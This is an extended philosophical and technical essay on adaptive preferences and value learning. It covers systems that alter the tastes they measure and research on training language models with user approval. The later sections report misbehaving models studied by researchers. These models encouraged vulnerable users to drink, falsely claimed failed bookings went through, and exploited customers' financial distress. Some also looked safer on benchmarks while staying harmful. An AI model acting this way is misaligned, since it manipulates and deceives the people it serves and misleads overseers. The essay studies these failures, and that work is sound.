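The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with people who may never have wanted what they lack. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, and published in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949). According to Sen's figures, as Nussbaum gives them in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. None of the widows chose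 "indifferent", the more subjective of the two ratings. Yet widows were particularly deprived in nutrition and health.

The conclusion that the widows were wrong about their health depends on evidence beyond their ratings. The widowers may also account for part of the gap. Nussbaum notes that people who are used to being looked after may complain more than others when they lose the person who looked after them. Sixty years later, India's National Sample Survey found illness 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers. Widows may have become more willing to report illness, although the two surveys covered different populations.

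Nussbaum's interviews give more detail about how people come to accept such conditions. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln, did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She thought this was simply how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad, but only later came to think she had a right not to be beaten.

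In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that people in such positions might lower their hopes because taking pleasure in small mercies, and wanting only what seems feasible, protects them from constant disappointment. This also helps unequal arrangements survive, because the people who lose most from them come to think them legitimate.

### What each target would record

A learner that targets choice can learn only about options people have had. The softmax rule compares a chosen option only with the others that were available. Clean water was not available in the village, so it does not enter the calculation. The women's choices would be equally probable whether clean water had a reward of −10 or +10, so they give the learner no evidence about it. The learner would do worse if it wrongly assumed that the village had a working tap. Each walk to the pond would then count as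 evidence against the tap, and the best-fitting reward for clean water would fall without limit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel warns more generally that an AI system relying on people's preferences may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

A similar problem arises when a person has an option in name only. Vasanti could have left her violent husband at any time, but she had no income, so staying showed only that she preferred it to destitution. A learner that recorded her options as "stay" and "leave" would miss that leaving meant destitution.

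Pleasure also adapts, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, which is above the middle of the scale. A comparison group averaged 3.82, and 22 lottery winners averaged 4.00, which is hardly higher. The researchers had no ratings from before the accidents or the wins, so the study can't show how far anyone adapted.

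The programme in Andhra Pradesh is a hard test for a learner that targets enjoyment. Afterwards, the women washed more, kept flies off their food, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that their discontent went "way up". A learner that sampled their feelings in those months might have recorded the programme as a harm. A hedonist can reply that the right measure is total enjoyment over time, and that clean water would prevent a great deal of pain from illness. This is a good reply if the water arrives. If it never does, the programme may have left the women with little besides cleaner habits and greater discontent, and an enjoyment-based learner would have reason not to repeat it in another village.

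Endorsement seems a better target, because people can disapprove of conditions they have grown used to, as Vasanti did to some extent. But Jayamma, as far as Nussbaum could tell, saw nothing wrong with her wage, so she might have endorsed it on Watson's account, which asks what a person judges defensible when calm. Brandt and Railton's remedy, more information, would help the village women, who knew no other way to live. It would do less for Jayamma, who knew what the men earned and did not think she was entitled to the same.

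The problem can get worse when a learner serves several people at once. Sen observes that some women in rural India, asked about their own welfare, reportedly answer in terms of their family's, and he argues that someone who gives their own well-being less weight will tend to get a worse deal at home. A standard model of bargaining shows how. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose a couple has ten measures of rice to divide and neither gets any without an agreement. If each cares only about their own share, Nash's rule gives them five measures each. Now suppose that the wife counts each measure her husband eats as worth a quarter of one she eats herself, while he counts only his own. If she receives x measures, the rule maximises

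(10 − x) × (x + ¼(10 − x))

which gives her about 3.3 measures and him 6.7. If she counted his rice at half the value of her own, she would get none. An assistant that planned the family's meals by this rule would feed her less because she asked for less. She might be generous, like the friend who gave up the last slice of pizza, or she might have learned as a girl that women eat last. Her stated preferences are the same in both cases.

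### What is wrong with an adaptive preference

Elster thinks the fault lies in how the preference came about. He contrasts adaptive preferences with autonomous ones, which a person has reflected on and chosen or at least endorsed. His practical test is that if people want to do something, and are free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. A learner could apply part of this test, because that requires knowing only what people want and what they could have had instead. The test would raise doubts about Jayamma's acceptance of her wage, since nobody was offering her a better one.

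But it would raise doubts about too much else. Nussbaum wanted as a child to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to fly, or to play professional basketball even though they will be short. Most of them drop the ambition when they see they can't achieve it, much as the fox did, and are better off for it. Nussbaum argues that these cases differ from Jayamma's in what the person gives up. A serf who stops hoping for political equality has given up something he has a right to, but nobody has a right to be a basketball star.

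The philosopher Ben Colburn has defended a version of the causal view on which preferences are defective if they formed through covert influences. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that a covert origin does not show that anything is wrong with a preference. The reply is persuasive at least for ordinary tastes. Most people came to like the food they grew up with through influences they never noticed, and they have no reason to distrust their liking for it.

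Nussbaum's alternative is a list of central capabilities, things that every citizen should have a real opportunity to do or be. The list includes being healthy, being safe from violence, being able to read and having political liberties. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would give no weight to a habitual preference for going without an item on the list, but she would count an equally habitual preference for having it. She treats the two differently on purpose, because she thinks that supposedly neutral procedures for filtering out bad preferences contain values anyway, and that it is more honest to state those values openly.

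Nussbaum wants to secure opportunities, which people may then decline. She describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it, but who vehemently opposed a campaign to make all women wear it. A learner following Nussbaum would protect Khala's freedom to choose without pressing her either way. But Nussbaum designed her list of capabilities for constitutions, and a personal assistant can't give anyone political liberties. Her argument does not support an assistant using the list to overrule individual requests.

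Serene Khader's account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is closer to what an assistant would need, because she wrote it for development workers deciding how to help particular people. It concerns preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that did not support flourishing, and would probably not have formed in better ones. People with such preferences need not be irrational or lack autonomy. The wife who eats last may believe she deserves less, or she may be giving up food to keep the goodwill of a husband she can't afford to lose. Telling her she deserves more would address only the first problem. An income of her own would be more useful for the second. Khader therefore treats a conflict with flourishing as a reason for suspicion, and expects outsiders to work out with the person what is going on.

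Many people outside philosophy would also resist calling such preferences irrational. *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often saw attitudes like hers as rational, free and a reflection of who she is. The survey measures what people think of her, so it can't show whether the attitudes serve her well. But it suggests that programming a learner to treat acceptance of abuse as a reasoning error would mean taking a contested position. Khader's account avoids that position, but it still requires an idea of basic flourishing, which someone has to supply.

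### When adapting is reasonable

Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person appraises them. This works well for the opera singer and the runner. If the runner now loves swimming and is glad of it, it would be cruel for a learner to keep suggesting marathons. But Jayamma might also have appraised her acceptance favourably, and it would then count as good by Bruckner's test. The test is a form of endorsement, so it has the same weakness when hardship has shaped the standards by which people judge.

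The strongest evidence against distrusting adapted preferences comes from disabled people. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with physical disabilities for research published in 1999. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported an excellent or good quality of life. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because outsiders expect such lives to go much worse.

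Outsiders tend to attribute the paradox to disabled people lowering their standards. There is some evidence for this, since people rate their health relative to others their own age, but *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research suggesting that such shifts can't be the main explanation. Healthy people also misjudge what being disabled would be like, because they focus on what would change, forget how much of life would stay the same, and underestimate how far people adapt. A learner that asked healthy people to rate life in a wheelchair would therefore get confident answers that weren't based on experience.

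The reports are compatible with disability affecting well-being. Nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities in the 1999 study did not report a good or excellent quality of life. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites work finding that well-being can fall after people become disabled, and that for some it declines over the long term. People may also understand the question differently from the researchers who ask it. *A Matter of Taste?*, which examines the daily lives of people with the paralysing disease ALS, argues that they answer by naming the good things they still experience, not by weighing good against bad. Their answers would then be sincere but would not measure the overall balance of pleasure and pain, which is what a hedonist wants to know.

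The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using adaptation to dismiss what disabled people say. An outsider who calls their contentment adaptive has usually already assumed that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, the same reasoning would let a hostile majority dismiss anyone who is content to be different from it, such as a gay person who doesn't want to be straight. Barnes's argument counts heavily against the causal test, because someone who can't walk and has stopped wanting to would fail it. It also bears on lists like Nussbaum's, because whoever includes "being able to move about freely" has to decide whether a content wheelchair user lacks something important or only lacks accommodations such as ramps.

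People who became disabled as adults are in one respect better witnesses than the women in Andhra Pradesh, because they have lived both with and without a disability. Someone who says after ten years in a wheelchair that life is good can compare it with walking, however imperfect their memory. The village women had never had clean water, so their contentment before the programme was poor evidence about whether they would prefer it, even for someone who fully trusted their judgement.

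### Widening the options and asking again

A learner could act on that difference without deciding that anyone is mistaken. Where people have known only one way of living, the learner could help make another available and then observe what they do. In Nussbaum's examples, the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back, and women who have learned to read find it valuable and even delightful. She says none of these changes in preference could plausibly happen in reverse. By Elster's distinction, that makes the new preferences look more like the result of learning than like another adaptation.

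But people also rarely go back to not wanting heroin. A change that lasts may mean that someone has discovered something good, or only that they now depend on it. The other results are ambiguous too:

| After the option opens | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes it and keeps it | Lack of options had held the earlier preference in place | Dependence, pressure from others, or no way back |
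| The person tries it and returns | The earlier life suited them | The new option was worse than promised, or the family punished them for taking it |
| The person never takes it | They prefer the life they have | Fear, cost, or an option that exists only on paper |

Observing for longer helps, as does keeping the old way of life available. Someone who stays with the new option when returning would be easy gives better evidence than someone who can't return. A learner could also check whether the person can actually use the new option. If Vasanti doesn't leave when a shelter opens, the reason may be that it doesn't take children.

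Opening an option also does more than reveal preferences that were there all along. The Andhra Pradesh programme set out to change how the women saw their situation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences partly through interaction, so a system that fits itself to one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. The women's later views are better informed than their earlier ones, but they are also the views the programme encouraged. (An AI system that opened the options itself would have the same kind of influence.)

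Asking about options that don't yet exist is quicker, and sometimes it is all a learner can do. People in a village without pipes can say they want piped water, even though none of their choices could show it. Private answers are more reliable, since Nussbaum notes that women often tell people they trust something very different from what they say in front of those with power over them. But people may be bad at predicting how much they would like an option they have never had, as healthy people are at predicting how they would feel about living with a disability. They may also not see the option as meant for them. At the Self-Employed Women's Association in Ahmedabad, a vegetable seller named Lila Datania made videos of poor women working as health workers, and said that women who watched them began to think they could do the same. A learner could show people such examples before asking,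 but this would influence their answers.

Asking can also hurt people. If Sen is right that modest desires protect people from disappointment, a learner that invites a woman to imagine a fair wage takes away some of that protection. Jayamma did not waste time yearning for another way to live, and an assistant that taught her to yearn for a wage it couldn't help her get might leave her worse off for years.

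## Systems that change the quantity they measure

An assistant that taught Jayamma to yearn for a fair wage would change what she wants while trying to help her. A system rewarded for satisfying people would gain from making such changes, because it can earn reward either by giving people more of what they want or by altering their wants until they are content with whatever is easy to provide. A value learner could alter its user's wants in the way the fox altered his own when he decided that the grapes were sour.

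When a system changes the quantity it measures, better measurement would not expose the change. If an app asks for a rating straight after its best clip, the answer is misleading, and a designer can fix that by asking at random times. But if the app has spent a year making someone crave its clips, the answer is accurate and the app has changed the person giving it. This can happen without the designer planning it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score.

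If the system targets choice, it can raise its score by strengthening a craving. In the earlier example of a drug and an evening with friends, a cue made the person far more likely to choose the drug, though they enjoyed it no more. Well-timed notifications might do the same for a video feed, and the month-long trial of companion chatbots suggests that attachment to an AI can grow while its appeal fades.

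A learner that targets enjoyment could raise it directly by stimulating a person's brain with an electrode. Less drastically, it could coax a music lover into enjoying an endless supply of cheaply made songs as much as they once enjoyed concerts.

A system that targets endorsement can persuade people to change what they endorse. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short chatbot conversations moved people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and the shift was still there 14 days later.

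*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can shape people's preferences, the less their purchases or engagement reveal about their welfare. It therefore calls for stronger evidence from other sources, including reflective endorsement. But endorsement is an independent check only if the system has not shaped it as well.

### Whose tastes should score the outcome

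Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's model, a person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

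Suppose a user values an evening of reading at 4 and an evening of short videos at 2. A first evening of videos would make them value videos at 9, while reading would stay at 4. The system plans two evenings. Let θ₀ be the user's state at the start, θ₁ their state after the first evening and θ₂ their state after the second. There are at least three ways to score the plan:

tastes at each moment: R_θ₀(first evening) + R_θ₁(second evening)

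final tastes: R_θ₂(first evening) + R_θ₂(second evening)

initial tastes: R_θ₀(first evening) + R_θ₀(second evening)

| Plan | Tastes at each moment | Final tastes | Initial tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading twice | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Videos twice | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The system should change the user's tastes under the first two rules and leave them alone under the third. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement roughly follow the first rule, because each click reflects the tastes the user has when clicking.

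Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's tastes at that moment, the total for converting him is positive from the third step on. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the original would never want to see such material and the converted Bob always would.

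Making the system plan less far ahead can sometimes prevent this. In the reading example, a system that looked only one evening ahead and used the user's current tastes would choose reading, 4 against 2. If the score for videos rose only to 5 after the first evening, videos would score lower than reading over two evenings, 7 against 8, but higher over four, 17 against 16. However, a system that plans only a short way ahead will count the click that clickbait gets today and miss the user's later loss of trust. A short horizon also gives no protection if the system scores outcomes by the user's final tastes, since even a single evening of videos would then score 9 against 4 for reading.

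Scoring everything by a person's initial tastes removes the direct reward for changing them, but it can trap people. If a therapy chatbot learned what Charlie approved of while he still endorsed his unhealthy habits of thought, it would keep encouraging those habits after he might have come to question them. This rule can even lead a system to change people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

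Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The table shows each rule applied to the two evenings, assuming the user would read if the system did nothing.

| What scores the plan | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at each moment | Videos | Rewards creating tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Final tastes | Videos | Ignores what the person wanted before the influence |
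| Initial tastes | Reading | Holds people to views they might outgrow |
| Tastes the person would have had without the system | Reading | Gives no credit for helping someone develop further |
| Tastes at each moment, with no influence allowed | Reading | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Current tastes, one step ahead | Reading | Misses delayed costs, as with clickbait |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
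| Every set of tastes the person could come to have, each of which must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Reading | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each rule either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last rule, their own proposal, allows influence when all of a person's possible selves would accept it. It then picks an acceptable plan for which any acceptable alternative that is better for some selves is worse for others. Doing nothing is always acceptable, and in Bob's case it is the only acceptable plan. They suggest that when no action available to a system is clearly good, its designers should ask whether to build it.

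Five of the eight rules choose reading, but such caution can also prevent a change that seems good. Suppose a child values computer games at 4 and reading at 2, and a first term of lessons would raise reading to 9. The numbers are the same as in the adult's case, so the rules that kept the adult away from short videos would keep the child from learning to read. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob: some other stories with identical mathematics make the influence look welcome. The arithmetic alone can't show which influence is legitimate. Their analysis also assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better data about people would not remove the difficulty.

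In this model, reward functions score what the system does, but they cannot directly score a change from one set of tastes to another, so they don't capture what people think of the change itself. For example, the adult might value videos at 9 and wish they didn't. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include preferences about such changes, which would allow it to represent second-order desires.

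### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model learns when users' approval is its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model predicted how each user would rate the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

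Simulated users had four kinds of conversation with the model. Some told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking or gambling, some asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, some wanted to book a trip or a table through a tool that always failed, and some asked political questions. When every simulated user rewarded bad answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people to drink, agreed with extreme political views and said that failed bookings had gone through.

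Most real users would not reward a therapist for telling them to drink, so the researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users vulnerable enough to do so. The background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. With only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. Encouraging everybody would have lost it good ratings from the other 98 per cent, so it scored best by treating the two groups differently. The researchers report that the effect did not depend on notes that called anyone gullible.

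The attempted fixes worked only in part:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, barely reduced the harm. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

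In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

This is good evidence that approval can reward manipulation, but weaker evidence that systems will learn to change what people value. Williams and colleagues call the behavior they found feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users. Their model mostly found people whose approval was easy to win. It came closest to changing users in the advice conversations, where it left out the drawbacks of a harmful activity and the simulated users became much more likely to try it.

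The experiments also used simulated users, who can be poor substitutes for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models flatter human users more than those users flatter them, but that simulated users flatter the models more. The experiments' result also held for the larger Gemma-2 models, but all the models tested are far weaker than the systems people use in late 2026.

In the main follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on three of the four kinds of conversation, with half the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy conversations but more in the advice and political ones. These results do not settle what would happen with newer models.

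Further experiments traced the difference to the cues in each task. Larger models were more cautious when given an explicit role as a therapist or told plainly that a user was vulnerable. They were also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that only hinted at a wish for approval. Safety training accounted for the caution, since two mid-sized models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model could earn high ratings harmlessly, for example by asking the user questions, so rewarding approval makes exploitation possible but not inevitable. They too used older models, and say that the pattern has not been tested on frontier models.

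*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots run for the public, reports that models predicting users' thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The team used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

### Why approval afterwards is not enough

*Constructive Alignment*, whose authors are Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, includes reflective endorsement in a larger set of requirements. It asks whether people would reject the course their life has taken, judged from the preferences they have at the end. If τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's state at the final time T, a policy passes when

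D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction in retrospect and ε is the most the designer will tolerate.

This test detects influence that people come to regret, but it misses successful persuasion, because the more completely a system changes someone, the less dissatisfaction remains to detect. After two evenings of videos, the user's final self scores them at 18, against 8 for reading, and has no complaint. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly, feels fine about it, and approves of how it went.

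Records of real conversations show the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

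In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. When harm had actually occurred, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and such conversations had low ratings. People who had adopted false beliefs, such as that they were under surveillance, mostly kept believing them, and their conversations had above-average ratings.

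Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because their method relied on people expressing regret within the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would have nothing to regret. Users' ratings are also imperfect evidence, since only some users give them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Waiting before asking people for their judgement would help with impulsive approval, but the shifts in moral judgement lasted at least two weeks, so a designer would have to wait longer than that.

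*Constructive Alignment* does not rely on the final judgement alone. One further requirement limits how far a system may move a person from where they would otherwise have been. If π is the system's policy, π₀ is a baseline for comparison and d is a measure of distance between preferences, then

Σ d(expected θ_t under π, expected θ_t under π₀) ≤ B

where the sum runs over all the time steps and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to the gap at any one time. In the reading example, the gap in how much the user values videos jumps from 0 to 7 after one evening, so a limit of 3 would rule the plan out however pleased the user was afterwards. Another requirement says that the system must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. That would count against an assistant that confirmed someone's fear of surveillance, even if they thanked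 it.

These limits are an improvement, but they need numerical thresholds that nobody has yet justified and a baseline that depends on the setting. For a tutoring system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor, because any good teacher would exceed a limit measured against no teaching. It also concedes that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline when a person's existing path already contains harm such as addiction or discrimination. A cap on influence treats both starting to use heroin and recovering from it as large changes.

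### Approval before and after

A designer could instead require people to approve of the influence both before and after it happens. This requirement is weaker than Carroll and colleagues' rule, which takes into account every self the person could become. It would protect Bob, Alice and the reader, whose earlier selves would all have refused, as well as Derek, whose later self hates being a poet.

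| Case | Approves before | Approves after | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader drawn into short videos | No | Yes | Blocked |
| A child who resists learning to read | No | Yes | Blocked |
| A drinker who refuses treatment but is later glad of it | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet until he is one | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Someone who asks for therapy and values the result | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

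The objection to this rule is that the first three rows have the same pattern of approval, so no rule that looks only at when a person approves can allow the lessons and the treatment while blocking the videos. The rule also favours whoever influences a person first. If another website had already converted Bob, his converted self could veto any attempt to show him better evidence.

For the child, the usual answer is that parents and schools may decide without the child's agreement to every lesson. That is reasonable, but their authority comes from a view about what is good for children, not from the child's endorsement. It is much harder to give an AI system similar authority over an adult who drinks.

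### Judging the method of influence

How the system causes a change may distinguish these cases better than when the person approves of it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a working test for one kind of illegitimate influence. The study had 15 language models act as a company's customer assistant, sometimes with a hidden instruction to promote an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, a customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

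Jiang and colleagues count a reply as exploitative if it turns something the customer has disclosed into a reason or pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs doesn't count. They compare each vulnerable customer with one who says the opposite, such as that money is not an issue. If the hidden goal increases exploitation more for the vulnerable customer than for the other, the model is targeting the vulnerability.

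By this test, 12 of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain. One of the newest, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the company's option, while the Gemini models did so in about nine out of ten replies when openly told to. The experiment tested obedience to a company's instructions, so it doesn't show what the models would learn from users' approval.

The test separates exploitation from ordinary persuasion. A teacher who tells a bored pupil that reading will open up better stories would pass, because the reason would be just as good if the pupil were not bored. An assistant would fail if it told a lonely drinker to start treatment because nobody else would put up with them, even though treatment might help. But people found exploitation harder to recognise than promotion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.90 on which replies promoted the company's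 option and 0.69 on which were exploitative. The test also applies only to sentences, so it would miss a video feed that changes someone's tastes without using words.

A designer also needs to know whether influence works, not only how manipulative it looks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Jiang and colleagues, citing this research, report that across 10,101 participants a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it manipulated people. A designer who only counted such tactics could miss the most effective influence.

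For silent influence, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* has more useful conditions than endorsement: disclosure, a way to contest what the system does, and reversibility. A feed's operator could tell users that two weeks of short videos will probably make books seem dull, and let them reset the feed. Many readers would presumably then leave. Reading lessons, by contrast, still work when a teacher explains what they are for, and someone who has learned to read can still spend every evening playing games. Disclosure is not a complete safeguard, since people who know what an advertisement is for may still want the product. But if a method stops working once people understand it, that is a bad sign, whatever they say afterwards.

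Under these conditions, an assistant could tell the drinker who refuses treatment what it involves, put them in touch with people who once refused it too, and ask again after a bad week, as long as it said why it was asking. If they still refused, it would have to stop, and some people who would later have been grateful for treatment would go on drinking. A designer who finds that unacceptable can let the assistant go further, but only by deciding that sobriety is better for the drinker, whatever the drinker thinks of it now.

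## Whether behaviour can reveal which quantity produced it

A drinker who refuses treatment may prefer drinking to sobriety, may be craving a drink, or may misunderstand what treatment involves. The refusal looks the same in each case. Whether a value learner can tell these cases apart by watching what else the drinker does depends on what it already assumes about how people turn their values into actions. A designer therefore cannot just choose a target and leave the learner to find it from the data alone.

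### Any behaviour fits any reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as having two parts. One is a reward function. The other is a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, meaning everything the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses. A learner can observe only the result:

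planner(reward function) = policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the policy perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing. The learner still can't work out which reward function and planner produced it, because for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

Here are four explanations of someone who scrolls through clips until one in the morning:

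| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the most rewarding action | 1 for whatever the scroller does, 0 for anything else | The scroller wants every swipe |
| Always takes the least rewarding action | −1 for whatever the scroller does, 0 for anything else | The scroller hates every swipe |
| Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | The scroller swipes by reflex and values nothing |
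| Plans sensibly, but gives in to cues late at night | Higher for sleep than for another clip | The scroller prefers sleep |

All four predict the same swipes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has other, milder ambiguities. For example, the unknown scale of a reward function doesn't affect which option is better, whereas here even the direction of the preference is unknown. An AI that knows nothing about the planner has no safe option either, because whatever it does, the person could have a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

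When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three explanations are almost as simple as the policy, because adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to produce each one.

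A realistic explanation of behaviour probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation needs a longer program, but they don't prove it.

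"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity can't separate a realistic explanation of behaviour from its exact opposite in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner barely lengthens the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A learner that relied on simplicity could therefore describe a scroller's habits in great detail without knowing whether the scroller loves or hates what those habits lead to. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was a single character long, but they would have to know the explanation first.

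People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Nobody thinks a chess player who blunders wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people did not get them from observation. Almost any such assumption would rule out the scroller who hates every swipe. Choosing between the scroller who wants every swipe and the one who prefers sleep is much harder, because serious theories support each. The first resembles Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, and the second resembles theories of self-control.

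Evidence about how someone made a decision can help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman playing poker with a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she stays in. Two goals, which are exact opposites in this hand, could explain her choice. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. An observer who saw that she worked out the odds from the cards, and stayed in because they favoured her, would know that she wanted the money.

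With a real brain, someone would first have to establish which activity represents the odds. The dopamine experiments do something similar on a small scale. They can show that a drug strengthened a rat's "wanting" and not its "liking", which lever presses alone can't show. But they can't determine which of the two a learner should treat as the reward.

### Assuming particular biases

A practical response is to assume that people plan sensibly apart from a few named biases, and to estimate their values and biases together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is close in time. In their model, a reward that is d steps away counts for

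reward / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of the bias. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to someone and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. At the start of a walk, the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café eight, so the doughnut counts for 1 and the meal for about 1.1. The person sets off for the café. But the route passes the doughnut shop, and at its door the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal, still three steps away, for only 2.5.

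A naive planner doesn't foresee that the doughnut shop will tempt it, so it takes the short route past the shop and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The usual softmax rule treats departures from the best plan as random, so it would have to attribute the detour to chance.

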